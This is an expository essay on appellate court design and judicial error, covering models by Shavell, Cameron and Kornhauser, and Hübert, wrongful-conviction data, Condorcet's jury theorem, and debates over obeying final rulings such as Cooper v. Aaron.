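A higher court can save money by looking at a case briefly before agreeing to hear it, as the U.S. Supreme Court does with petitions for certiorari. In his 2010 article, Shavell works out when such discretionary review is worthwhile. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a brief look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. After the brief look, the court puts the chance of reversal at either 10 percent or 90 percent.

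Suppose the losing party starts with a 15 percent chance of winning. A full appeal is then worth $37,500 on average, well below its cost. The brief look also loses money. It costs $20,000 and finds a promising case about 6 percent of the time. A promising case is worth $125,000 after the cost of the full appeal, so the look is worth about $7,800 on average. If the party starts with a 25 percent chance, the look finds a promising case almost 19 percent of the time and is worth about $23,400, slightly more than it costs.

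With these figures, the brief look is best when the initial chance is between about 23 and 69 percent. Below that range, the case should end. Above it, the court would probably agree to hear the case anyway, so going straight to a full appeal is cheaper. If a reversal were worth $500,000, the range would fall to about 15 to 58 percent.

Only the losing party knows the initial chance, so Shavell would let that party choose between a brief look and a full appeal at the first level. He found no legal system that offers both. The party's choice wouldn't always be best for society, because appellants don't pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they tend to appeal too often. Shavell would keep screening compulsory at the U.S. Supreme Court, partly because some of that court's most useful work, such as resolving conflicts between lower courts, may be worth much more to the public than to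 the person appealing.

The threat of appeal can also improve decisions, even when nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, considers a trial judge who would like to depart from the correct decision. Suppose the correct award is $100,000, an appeal costs $10,000, and a judge who favours the plaintiff would like to award $150,000. If he awards more than $110,000, the defendant will save money by appealing, and the appeal court will cut the award to $100,000. So he awards $110,000 and the defendant pays. Random inspections could also restrain the judge, but only if somebody carried them out. The threat of appeal works less well when only one side can appeal, as with Social Security benefits, because a claimant won't appeal an award that is too generous.

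Extra tiers weaken this restraint. If the example had a middle court whose judges also favoured the plaintiff, and appealing from it to the top court cost another $10,000, the middle court could set the award at $110,000 without provoking a second appeal. The trial judge could then award $120,000, because a defendant who appealed would spend $10,000 to save $10,000. With more levels, trial decisions can differ from what the top court wants by up to the total cost of the appeals in between. This is a reason to have fewer tiers, though it assumes that the top court could handle the middle court's cases.

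### Why three tiers can be enough

Cameron and Kornhauser let judges make the inference that Schwartz said they would. In the main model of their 2006 chapter, the litigants know who deserves to win, and the best hierarchy for correcting errors has exactly three tiers. *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2005) summarises and extends that model.

A plaintiff sues a defendant for a sum d. By the end of the trial, both know whether the defendant owes it. The judge may not know, perhaps because the decisive evidence is inadmissible, and then she picks the more likely answer. Each appeal costs the appellant c. The higher court has some chance of finding the truth, and if it doesn't, it can still draw conclusions from the appeal itself. All the judges want the right party to win.

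With two tiers, the outcome depends on whether a defendant who owes the money will appeal. Suppose an appeal costs c = 10 and the judgment is d = 100. If he accepts the judgment, he pays 100. If he appeals, he pays 10, plus another 100 if the court finds the truth. If the court doesn't find it, the judges assume that an appellant must deserve to win, and he pays nothing more. When the court finds the truth 95 percent of the time, appealing costs him 105 on average, so he accepts the judgment. When it finds the truth 80 percent of the time, appealing costs him 90 on average, so he appeals. He is deterred only if the court's probability of finding the truth is above 0.9, or 1 − c/d in general.

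Above that line, the only people who appeal are those who wrongly lost. The court is then right to reverse whenever it is unsure, and every case ends correctly.

Below the line, much of Schwartz's problem comes back. Suppose the trial judges can't resolve 100 cases, in which 60 of the defendants owe the money, and rule against all 100. The 40 who owe nothing all appeal. In the equilibrium that Cameron and Kornhauser describe, about 40 of the other 60 also appeal, which is just enough to make an appeal useless as evidence. If the appellate court finds the truth in 80 percent of these 80 appeals, 16 remain unresolved. It reverses half of them more or less at random, so 8 of the original 100 cases end wrongly.

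A third tier helps because it lets the plaintiff appeal too. Suppose a defendant who owes the money appeals and fools the middle court. The plaintiff knows the reversal was wrong, so he appeals to the top court. The judges there either find the truth or infer it from his appeal, and they rule for him. The defendant still pays the 100, plus 10 for his own appeal. He expects this, so he doesn't appeal.

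That leaves only the people who wrongly lost at trial. The middle court knows this and reverses when it is unsure. The other side knows that the reversal is correct and gives up, so the top court hears no cases. The top court must still be able to find the truth with probability above 1 − c/d, or people who rightly lost in the middle court will appeal in the hope that it makes a mistake. The lower courts don't have to meet any minimum accuracy. Cameron and Kornhauser argue that the top court will meet its condition because an idle court could spend as much time as it needed on any case that did arrive.

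In the calculation at the start, errors never reached zero because a fifth of the people who had rightly lost kept appealing whatever the courts did. Here, those people stop appealing because they expect to lose. Once three tiers have brought errors to zero, a fourth tier has nothing to correct.

The condition gets harder to meet as the stakes rise, so this kind of sorting works worst where mistakes do the most harm. If an appeal costs 10 and the sum at stake is 1,000, the top court must find the truth more than 99 percent of the time. A prisoner sentenced to death, like Clyde Brown, has so much to lose that no realistic cost will discourage him, whether or not he deserves to win. Making appeals cheaper also makes the condition harder to meet, even though it helps poor litigants who wrongly lost.

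Kastellec points out that the result fits real courts fairly well. Most judicial hierarchies, including the U.S. federal courts, have three tiers, and each tier hears fewer cases than the one below. This fit isn't strong evidence for the model, because Cameron and Kornhauser model only the correction of errors, while many supreme courts choose their own cases and spend much of their time developing the law. Some important cases also go through fewer tiers. *Rulemakings Missing Tier* (2011) describes how challenges to U.S. federal agency rules usually begin and end with one panel of three appeal judges, even though the ruling applies nationwide. The U.S. Supreme Court could take these cases but rarely does.

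### When only one side knows the truth

Litigants often don't know who deserves to win. A patient who sues a surgeon may never find out whether the surgeon was careless. If a careless surgeon loses at trial and then fools the middle court, the patient may not realise that the reversal was wrong, so the threat of a further appeal is weaker.

Cameron and Kornhauser's 2005 article deals with the case where the defendant always knows the truth and the plaintiff learns it at trial only some of the time. They propose that a lower court should rule against the side that knows the truth when the evidence is inconclusive. In a malpractice suit, a careful surgeon will then appeal, and a careless one will accept the judgment. The judge should rule this way even if she thinks the surgeon was probably careful.

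Courts at different levels can apply the rule. If only the trial court uses it, the middle court reverses when it is unsure and the top court again hears no cases. This works only if plaintiffs learn the truth often enough to keep careless defendants from appealing. With c = 10, d = 100 and a middle court that finds the truth half the time, plaintiffs have to learn it in at least 80 percent of the cases that the trial court couldn't resolve.

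If both lower courts use the rule, plaintiffs don't need to learn anything. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants were careful, and each lower court finds the truth half the time. The trial court clears 20 of the 40 and wrongly rules against the other 20, who appeal. The middle court clears 10 of those, and the last 10 go to the top court, which reverses the rulings against them. Every case still ends correctly if the top court meets the condition of 1 − c/d. In another version, only the middle court uses the rule, but Cameron and Kornhauser think the version with both lower courts works under the widest range of conditions.

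The top court now has work to do, and its accuracy depends partly on how many mistakes the lower courts leave for it. Cameron and Kornhauser therefore expect a sensible designer to spend money on all three tiers, whereas in the earlier model only the top court's quality mattered. They remark that "adding a fourth tier appears unnecessary". If the three courts are good enough, no errors are left, and if they aren't, spending money to improve them achieves what a fourth court would have.

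It's hard to imagine judges openly following this rule. A judge would have to tell a surgeon that she was probably careful but would lose anyway, so that she could prove her care by paying for an appeal. In a criminal trial, the same approach would reverse the presumption of innocence. Cameron and Kornhauser acknowledge that lower courts' judgments would no longer match the judges' own beliefs, and that in many disputes neither side knows everything. After a road accident, for example, each driver may know how careful he was but not how careful the other was. They expect some of their results to carry over to such cases but say that a definite answer needs a more complicated model.

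### How appeals can cause errors

The possibility of appeal may change how trial judges behave. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019) studies a trial judge who has no preference between the parties and chooses how much work to put into a case. She wants to get the answer right and avoid being reversed. The losing party then decides how hard to look for a mistake, which is easier for one party than the other, perhaps because it has better lawyers.

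If the judge minds reversal more than she values a correct result, she favours the stronger party in close cases, because the weaker party is less likely to find her mistake. If she cares more about the correct result, she favours the weaker party and relies on the stronger one to catch any error. The second pattern resembles Cameron and Kornhauser's rule of deciding against the informed side, and it is the only one their 2005 model produces, because the judges in that model don't mind being reversed.

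In one of Hübert's numerical examples, the judge's loss from a reversal is six times her gain from a correct result, and preparing an appeal is nearly twice as costly for the plaintiff as for the defendant. With these figures, Hübert's equation implies that she rules for the plaintiff only if she thinks he is more than about 56 percent likely to be in the right. An impartial judge would need only more than 50 percent. The bias affects only close cases, but it always favours the same kind of litigant.

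Appeals also change how hard the judge works. If she cares more about getting the result right than about being reversed, she works less than she would without appeals, because she expects the loser to find her mistakes. If she cares more about being reversed, she works more, at least when the extra work gives her reliable information. Even then, she can do less work in close cases by favouring the stronger party than she would if she decided them impartially.

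Unequal parties are common. Hübert reports that about 25 percent of the federal civil cases filed in 2016 had plaintiffs without lawyers, and about 3 percent had defendants without them. His model doesn't show how much real judges mind reversal, although he cites research suggesting that they try to avoid it. In the opening illustration, the effect would have to raise the error rate at trial from 20 to about 32 percent before the first appeal court did more harm than good.

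### What the models assume about the top court

None of these models explains why the top court should be right. The arithmetic at the start assumes a success rate for it. In Shavell's 2006 model, the court chooses the best decision for society. In Cameron and Kornhauser's, it can miss the truth but can't be confidently mistaken, because its evidence either reveals the answer or reveals nothing. In Hübert's, the appeal court wants the correct result, and the losing party can't mislead it with fabricated evidence.

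Kastellec contrasts models like Cameron and Kornhauser's, in which all judges want the same thing, with what political scientists call agency models, in which lower judges may disagree with the higher court about the law. In agency models, an error is a decision that departs from the higher court's preferred rule, so the top court is right by definition, like the scorer in Hart's game of scorer's discretion.

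Shavell considers a top court whose goals differ from what is best for society. His model works as before, except that lower judges stay close to whatever the top court prefers. If a supreme court misreads a statute, for example, a well-run hierarchy will spread the misreading to every trial court. People who would have won under the correct reading will expect to lose and stop appealing, and the drop in appeals will look like success.

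In Cameron and Kornhauser's best case, litigants behave well because they know how accurate the top court is. But that court never hears a case, so litigants have no record from which to learn its accuracy.

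## How often is a final court wrong, and how can anyone tell?

Supreme courts publish their results, and the figure people quote most often is the reversal rate, the share of its cases in which the top court reverses the lower court. Ballotpedia counts 47 reversals and 16 affirmances by the U.S. Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2024, a rate of 74.6 percent, compared with an average of 71.4 percent since 2007. The rate may have dropped since then. Overley (2026), in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, reports that the justices found fault with federal appeals courts less often in the term that ended in June 2026.

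The justices' reversal rate doesn't show how often lower courts are wrong, because the justices choose which cases to hear and have little reason to choose one that everyone thinks the lower court got right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lower courts decide 40,000 cases a year and get 2,000 wrong. The justices pick 60 that look doubtful and reverse 45, or 75 percent. If the lower courts got only 400 wrong, the justices could still find 60 doubtful cases and reverse 45.

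Small numbers make comparisons between courts less reliable. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) lists four regional federal appeals courts with a reversal rate of 100 percent, but for one of them, the Ninth Circuit, that rate is based on four cases. The Fifth Circuit had the most reversals, ten, but a lower rate, 77 percent, because the justices also affirmed it three times. In a comment on his own legal newsletter, David Lat quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who argues that a fair comparison must account for how many appeals each court decides. By that measure, he thinks the Fifth Circuit's rate was "decidedly middling".

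Even in a perfect sample, a reversal would show only that two courts disagreed, as Jackson pointed out. A supreme court that misread every statute could also reverse 75 percent of the decisions it reviewed. The final court's own decisions have no reversal rate, because the super-Supreme Court Jackson imagined doesn't exist.

### What dissents show

Disagreement among the justices is a little more informative. They decided 42 percent of cases unanimously in the 2024-25 term, according to SCOTUSblog. In the next term, KEYT reported that 43 percent of the first 50 decisions were unanimous, and expected the share to fall because eight cases, probably contentious ones, were still undecided. News From The States reported that 28.8 percent of that term's decisions were 6–3.

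If a case has one right answer, a 6–3 vote means that either three justices or six are wrong. Dissenters are always the smaller group, so the dissent rate is the lowest possible error rate. Epstein, Martin and Nelson calculate that the average justice voted with the majority in 83 percent of argued cases in the 2024 term. On that assumption, the average justice was wrong in at least about 17 percent of them.

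There is no similar minimum error rate for the Court as a whole. The majority may have been right in every divided case, or the dissenters may have been, and a unanimous decision can also be wrong. If Hart was correct that legal rules sometimes don't settle a case, some of these cases had no single right answer.

### Innocent people on appeal

Measuring error requires a source for the right answer other than the courts. DNA testing provides one for a small class of cases. Brandon Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008) examined the cases of the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction, between 1989 and April 2007. All had been in prison for rape or murder. Eyewitness testimony had helped convict 79 percent of them, and 16 percent had falsely confessed.

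Courts had given written reasons in 133 of the 200 cases, so Garrett could follow those appeals. Only 33 of the 133 prisoners had raised a claim related to innocence, and three won on it by showing that the state had concealed favourable evidence. Twenty had argued directly that new evidence showed they were innocent, and all twenty lost. Counting every ground, including purely procedural ones, 18 of the 133 (14 percent) won a reversal that survived further appeal. Judges referred to the prisoner's guilt in half of the cases, and in 13 they called the evidence of it "overwhelming". One federal appeals court ruled that an expert's false testimony about hair had been harmless, even though an early DNA test had already excluded the prisoner, Larry Holdren.

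A 14 percent reversal rate is encouraging only if people who were probably guilty won less often. Garrett checked this by pairing each exonerated prisoner who had not been on death row with a randomly chosen prisoner convicted of the same crime in the same state and period. Courts reversed 9 percent of the exonerated prisoners' convictions and 10 percent of the others. The comparison group may include some innocent people, since nobody tested them, but there is little sign here that appeals were picking out the innocent.

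The prisoners themselves did some of the sorting that Shavell's theory predicts. Outside death row, 31 percent of the innocent group went on to ask for further review in the state courts after their first appeal, against 15 percent of the comparison group. For federal habeas the figures were 17 and 9 percent. So people who knew they were innocent kept trying about twice as often, and it didn't get them more reversals. (Persistent prisoners may also have been more likely to get a DNA test, which would exaggerate the difference.)

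There are two reasons not to read 14 percent as the rate at which appeals rescue innocent people. First, Garrett's sample leaves out innocent prisoners who won a reversal and then an acquittal, because they never needed a DNA test, so the true rate is probably higher. Second, American appeals mostly don't address whether the prisoner committed the crime, since they are generally limited to procedural errors, as *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* notes. Still, the earlier illustration of repeated appeals assumed that an appeal corrects a wrong decision 70 percent of the time, which now looks very optimistic for wrong verdicts on guilt.

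Of the 133, 31 asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear their cases, and it declined 30 times. A denial of certiorari expresses no view of the merits, so those refusals don't count as 30 mistakes. In the one case it took, the Court ruled in 1988 against Larry Youngblood, who complained that the police had failed to preserve biological evidence properly. Twelve years later, better technology made it possible to test the degraded samples, and the results cleared him. But the justices had decided what the Constitution requires of police who store evidence, and that decision could be correct even though Youngblood was innocent. No laboratory test can show whether it was correct, and nothing comparable to DNA testing exists for most of what a supreme court decides.

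### From counting exonerations to estimating a rate

The National Registry of Exonerations collects American cases since 1989 in which new evidence of innocence led officials to lift all the legal consequences of a conviction. It held 3,797 cases when it was consulted for *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*. *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (Levy, 2026) quotes the Registry's latest annual report, which lists 97 exonerations for 2025, including 31 in which no crime had happened. The total of 97 is the lowest in any of the Registry's annual reports since 2013, but it will rise as the Registry learns of more cases. The 2024 figure has already risen from 147 to 158.

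A low count of exonerations could mean that courts are making fewer mistakes or that fewer people are looking for them. The count jumps when somebody uncovers a cluster of wrongful convictions. In 2022, for example, 99 of the exonerations were for drug crimes in Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant and his colleagues had planted drugs and weapons on more than 200 people over the years.

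In *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate for American criminal convictions at 0.027 percent by dividing the known exonerations by the number of all felony convictions. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) call this claim "silly" in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. Almost all the known exonerations came from a small subset of murder and rape cases, but the felony total also includes burglary, car theft and tax evasion, and hardly anyone re-examines those convictions.

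Gross and colleagues studied death row because people do check convictions there. Defendants nearly always have lawyers, courts review their cases repeatedly, and officials are afraid of executing an innocent person. But most people leave death row alive, usually resentenced to life in prison, and then the attention stops. Gross and colleagues estimate that the chance of exoneration falls to about one-eighth of what it was. A simple count of exonerations therefore misses innocent people who left death row before anyone found the evidence.

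They dealt with this by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medicine for trials in which some patients drop out. It recalculates the risk at each point in time using only the people still under observation. Suppose 100 people arrive on death row, and the state exonerates two in the first decade. Another 48 then get life sentences, and of the 50 who remain, the state exonerates one in the second decade. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 3 percent. The estimator multiplies the chance of getting through the first decade without exoneration (98 percent) by the chance for the second (49 out of 50, also 98 percent). The result is 96 percent, which puts the exoneration rate at about 4 percent. This method assumes that the 48 who left would have had the same chance of exoneration in the second decade as the 50 who stayed.

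The real data covered 7,482 death sentences from 1973 to 2004. By then, officials had exonerated 117 people, or 1.6 percent. In 107 of these cases, the exoneration process began while the prisoner was on death row. The estimator gave a cumulative exoneration rate of 4.1 percent after 21.4 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent.

The assumption about people who leave is false, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge. Executed prisoners were probably less likely to be innocent than those who stayed, and prisoners resentenced to life were probably more likely, because judges and governors tend to spare people whose guilt they doubt. Gross and colleagues therefore did a second calculation, giving executed prisoners no chance of exoneration and resentenced prisoners twice the average chance, and got 4.4 percent. The doubling is a judgment, and with only the average chance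 for resentenced prisoners, the same formula gives about 3.3 percent.

Another objection is that some of the 117 exonerated prisoners may have been guilty. If a tenth were, the estimate would fall to 3.7 percent, and if a fifth were, to 3.3 percent. A reviewer of the article pointed out that the estimate could also be too low, because not every prisoner gets a campaign to clear his name, and suggested a model that allows for this. Gross and colleagues thought the idea was good but needed better data. Their own method treats everyone who remained on death row past 21.4 years as guilty, which lowers the estimate.

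Scalia responded differently to DNA exonerations, arguing that they show the system correcting itself. The figures support this only in part. If 4.1 percent of the 7,482 people sentenced to death were innocent, that is about 307 people, of whom about 190 had not been exonerated. Some of those 190 had been sentenced recently and may have been exonerated since. Gross and colleagues think that most innocent people sentenced to death are never exonerated, and that the largest group of them will die in prison while serving life sentences.

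The 4.1 percent figure is an error rate for trial verdicts in capital cases, not for Supreme Court decisions, and Gross and colleagues warn against applying it to other crimes. It does show that a substantial number of errors can remain even after extensive review.

### Why a top court might still be more accurate

Nobody has a direct measure of how often supreme courts get the law right, but there are reasons to expect them to do better than the courts below. They have more time for each case. The U.S. Supreme Court heard 59 cases in the 2025-26 term (Bomboy 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*). The lawyers are often specialists, outside groups file briefs, and several lower courts may have already written opinions on both sides of the question. But the justices also take the hard cases, so they could easily be wrong more often than lower courts even if they are better judges.

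The top court also has more judges, and here there is some mathematics. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote can be much more accurate than any of the voters. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, so that one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. Three judges are all right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, since any of the three could be the odd one out. Together that makes 78 percent. In general, for an odd number n of judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

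Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. For nine judges and p = 0.7, this comes to 90 percent.

| Each judge is right | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% |

The first row matters as much as the others. If judges are wrong more often than right on some kind of question, for instance because of a shared prejudice, adding judges makes the court worse.

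The assumption of independence is far from true for judges on the same court. They read the same briefs and trial record, and they learned the same methods of reading them. In the extreme case, where training makes all nine give the same answer every time, the majority would be right 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single judge.

Less extreme cases aren't much better. Suppose that in a quarter of cases the record is misleading, perhaps because a key document is missing, and each judge is then right only 10 percent of the time. In the other cases each judge is right 90 percent of the time. The average judge is still right 70 percent of the time, but a majority of nine is right in only about 75 percent of cases, because it gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Adding judges cannot raise that above 75 percent unless someone also corrects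 the record, for example by finding the missing document.

The justices' votes don't look independent either. Nine independent judges who were each right 70 percent of the time would be unanimous in about 4 percent of cases. At 83 percent, the ceiling that the dissents imply, they would be unanimous in 19 percent. The justices were unanimous in 42 percent. The example with the misleading records produces unanimity in 39 percent of cases, and a quarter of those unanimous decisions are wrong. This isn't evidence that a quarter of the Court's unanimous decisions are wrong, because a court that heard many easy cases would agree just as often. The voting record can't show whether the justices agreed because they were right or because they made the same mistake.

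Criminal retrials are a real example of the second. Twelve of the people in Garrett's study won a new trial before any DNA test, and new juries convicted them again. Two of them had three trials. The new juries had no loyalty to the first verdict, but presumably heard much of the same evidence. (The sample couldn't include anyone the second jury acquitted, so it doesn't show how often a second jury repeats the mistake.) Subramanyam Vedam, who is on the Registry's list for 2025, was convicted twice of the same murder in Pennsylvania, in 1983 and 1988, and spent more than 40 years in prison. His lawyers eventually found mistakes in the state's analysis of the bullet wounds and evidence that undermined a key witness.

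A second opinion is most useful when it draws on something the first one lacked. This is the best argument for a top court whose judges have different backgrounds, and for letting outsiders file briefs.

### Which errors a legal system accepts

Since some errors will survive any number of tiers, a legal system has to decide which ones to accept. In the earlier illustration of repeated appeals, a legislature that stops after two rounds accepts 21 errors that a third would have removed, but saves about $2.4 million and gets answers sooner. Delay from another round also matters to the winners, most of whom deserved to win and can't rely on the judgment until the appeals are over.

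Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect people. If a court orders the wrong driver to pay for a dented car, he loses about as much as the other driver would have lost from the opposite mistake. So in most civil cases the court asks which side is more likely to be right. In a criminal case, convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose it is ten times as bad, as William Blackstone's maxim about ten guilty persons escaping roughly suggests. If p is the probability of guilt, convicting does less expected harm than acquitting only when p is greater than 10 × (1 − p), which means above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Courts don't put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", but this is the usual way to explain the standard.

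The law is stricter about errors in criminal cases than in civil ones, but only about false convictions. If 100 defendants are each 80 percent likely to be guilty on the evidence, all 100 lose under the civil standard, and about 20 of those decisions are wrong. Under a criminal standard of 91 percent, all 100 go free, and about 80 of those decisions are wrong. The criminal standard allows more errors in total to avoid the worse kind. Appeals in the United States also protect more against false convictions than against false acquittals. A convicted defendant can appeal, but the prosecution can't appeal an acquittal, so a mistaken acquittal is final at once.

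In practice, the care is very uneven even among convictions. Gross and colleagues report that death sentences make up less than a tenth of 1 percent of American prison sentences but produced about 12 percent of the known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. Spending the most effort where the punishment is irreversible is defensible. It is harder to defend the drop in effort when a death sentence becomes a life sentence, because the prisoner is no less likely to be innocent but becomes much less likely to be exonerated.

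About 95 percent of felony convictions come from plea bargains, and hardly anyone reviews those afterwards. In Harris County, Texas, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory had tested what they were carrying, which turned out not to be illegal drugs. The county cleared nearly 140 defendants of drug possession in the four years to 2016. Waiting for the lab results would have prevented those convictions without an extra court of appeal.

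## Why do people obey a final decision they think is wrong?

A final court makes some mistakes, and many of the people who have to act on its decisions will notice them. Unlike Clyde Brown, who had no say in whether North Carolina carried out his sentence, a governor who loses a case can choose whether to comply, and so can the officials who work for him. They usually comply, even when they have good arguments that the judges misread the law.

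A full answer has to cover both reasons and causes. A reason justifies obeying, whether or not anyone acts on it. A cause is whatever actually gets people to obey, such as habit, fear of jail or loyalty to the court, even if the court doesn't deserve obedience. Lawyers and philosophers mostly argue about reasons, while political scientists and psychologists try to measure causes.

### The settlement argument

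Justice Louis Brandeis gave the usual reason in a 1932 dissent. In most matters, he wrote, it is more important that the law "be settled than that it be settled right". If a statute doesn't make clear whether a contract needs a witness, people can live with either answer as long as they know it before they sign. But Brandeis was thinking of errors that a legislature could fix. When the Court misreads the Constitution, he wrote, a legislative fix is practically impossible, which is why the Court had often overruled its own constitutional decisions.

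The law professors Alexander and Schauer (2000), in *Defending Judicial Supremacy*, apply the idea to constitutional decisions anyway, defending an argument they first made in 1997. People disagree about what should be done, and law gives them an answer they can act on while they still disagree. A popular president might think the two-term limit foolish, but he has a reason to respect it, because everyone benefits from having the question settled. But the text of the Constitution is often unclear, so someone has to decide what it means. Alexander and Schauer argue that if officials should obey a constitution they think is mistaken, they should for the same reason obey an interpretation they think is mistaken. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason, since it applies whether or not the decision is correct. It is a reason only to obey, so a driver can keep to 55 miles an hour and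 still campaign for a limit of 70.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 governors would each read an unclear clause correctly 80 percent of the time, and the Supreme Court only 70 percent. If every governor follows his own reading, ten get it wrong on average. If they all follow the Court, the average is 15, because there is a 30 percent chance that all 50 are wrong together. Settlement gives the whole country one rule but adds five mistakes on average. That is probably worthwhile for a rule about witnesses, but it looks much worse if the clause determines who can be enslaved.

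In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. Abraham Lincoln refused to accept the decision as a rule for the other branches of government. Alexander and Schauer say that the Court was right, from its own position, to demand obedience, and that Lincoln may have been right to refuse it. They argue that an authority has to claim obedience without exceptions, but the people under it can't give up their own moral judgment. The law professor Emily Sherwin objected that this makes a ruling one consideration among others, and that only a firm rule can provide the stability they promise.

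If people could disobey a final decision whenever they felt sure enough that it was wrong, the stability provided by a rule of obedience would depend on how often they felt that sure. Alexander and Schauer want officials to follow even decisions they consider both wrong and harmful, because nearly every constitutional dispute is also a dispute about policy. Otherwise, a police officer who disliked the law on search warrants would have an excuse to search without one.

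### Who should do the settling?

A legislature can settle questions too. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2006) imagines a society with a working democracy and working courts, whose members take rights seriously but disagree about what they are. He agrees that these people need to settle such questions so that they can act together, even though they will still disagree. They can't adopt a rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates someone's rights, because they disagree about whether it does.

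Any procedure will sometimes produce the wrong answer. Waldron therefore asks what anyone could tell a citizen who has lost and still reasonably believes that she was right. She might ask about the people who decided, "Why them? Why not me?" If the legislature decided, a fairly good answer is that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members. She might also ask why the members who agreed with her didn't get more weight, and the answer is that majority voting treated all the members equally. A court can give her the second answer, since judges also vote by majority, but it has trouble with the first because she had no such vote in choosing the judges.

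Defenders of courts usually reply that judges are more likely than legislators to decide questions about rights correctly. Waldron finds the evidence for this inconclusive at best. He compares the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which recognised a constitutional right to abortion, with a 1966 debate in the British House of Commons on a bill to liberalise abortion law. The opinion runs to about fifty pages, with only a few paragraphs on the moral questions. The Commons debate fills about a hundred pages of the official record, mostly on those questions, and opponents of the bill praised the way their colleagues had listened. The debate shows that a legislature can discuss rights seriously, but it is weaker evidence that legislatures normally do, because it is a single case and the parties had suspended their usual discipline for it.

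Alexander and Schauer prefer the Court because they expect its answers to last longer than those of Congress. Its nine members serve for life, and it usually follows its own precedents. They admit that nobody had carefully compared how stable the two are. On abortion, Parliament's settlement has lasted longer than the Court's. The basic framework of Britain's 1967 act survives, while the Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022).

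Waldron limits his argument to societies that meet his assumptions, and he concedes that the United States may not be one of them. If officials keep part of the population from voting, as they did across much of the American South in the 1950s, the legislature has no good answer to "Why not me?" either.

### *Cooper v. Aaron*

Lincoln's position on *Dred Scott* is an early example of the view that each branch of government should interpret the Constitution for itself. He accepted that the judgment decided Scott's own case but denied that Congress and the president had to adopt its reasoning. In 1862 he signed a law banning slavery in the territories despite the ruling. A century later, segregationists used the same distinction between a judgment and a precedent.

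In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. The school board of Little Rock, Arkansas, was not a party to the case. It came under a court order only when a local federal judge approved its desegregation plan. A state court then ordered the board not to desegregate, and Governor Orval Faubus used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of Central High School. President Dwight Eisenhower sent federal troops to escort them in. After months of turmoil, the federal district court gave the board another thirty months to carry out the plan, but an appeals court reversed that decision.

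In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court. It said its ruling on the delay was "enough to dispose of the case", but it also declared that its interpretation of the Constitution in *Brown* was "the supreme law of the land". On this view, even officials who had never been parties to *Brown* had to follow it. All nine justices signed the opinion, which presented these principles as settled doctrine.

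Blackman (2019), in *The Irrepressible Myth of Cooper v. Aaron*, argues that they were new. He studied the papers of eight of the justices and traced the opinion through six drafts. Justice William Brennan, its main author, at first relied heavily on older cases such as *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Court had struck down part of a federal statute. After his colleagues commented, he relied on those cases less with each draft. Blackman concludes that the justices knew they were claiming a new power. He also objects that a court normally binds only the parties before it, since nobody else has had a chance to argue.

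The drafts are good evidence of the history, but they don't show that the claim was a bad one. Alexander and Schauer concede that neither the text nor the founders made the Court the Constitution's supreme interpreter. They think this doesn't matter, because the Constitution itself has authority only while Americans accept it. To illustrate this, they published a constitution naming themselves as the supreme interpreters, announced that it was in force and signed it. It met all its own conditions for validity but changed nothing, because Americans didn't accept it. Hart's account of officials' shared practice similarly implies that if most officials now treat the Court's readings as binding, that is the rule, whatever its origin.

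Many Southern officials did not treat the Supreme Court's desegregation rulings as binding. Little Rock's high schools stayed closed for the whole school year after *Cooper*, and Blackman describes an attempt to evade the ruling by leasing public schools to private corporations. The Court did not mention *Cooper* again for five years, while the resistance continued. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg reports that only 1.2 percent of black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children in 1963–64. Congress then let federal agencies withhold money from segregated schools, and soon afterwards greatly increased the money available. By 1972–73 the figure was above 90 percent. Judges also issued stronger orders in those years, so Congress was not solely responsible for the change, but the Court's declaration that its word was supreme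 had not been enough to desegregate the schools.

### Loyalty that survives disappointment

People often accept rulings they dislike. Alexander and Schauer mention the Supreme Court's decisions against New Deal laws in the 1930s and against school prayer in the 1960s. These decisions were very unpopular, but most people did not conclude that the Court had no right to make them.

Political scientists explain this obedience by distinguishing specific support, which is satisfaction with an institution's recent actions, from diffuse support, which is loyalty to the institution itself. Researchers measure diffuse support by asking questions such as whether it might be better to do away with the Supreme Court if it kept making decisions that people disagreed with. In a 1992 article based on a national survey from 1987, Gregory Caldeira and James Gibson found that ordinary Americans' loyalty to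 the Court had little to do with their opinion of its rulings and was more closely related to their commitment to democratic values. Among politically active people, opinions of the rulings mattered more.

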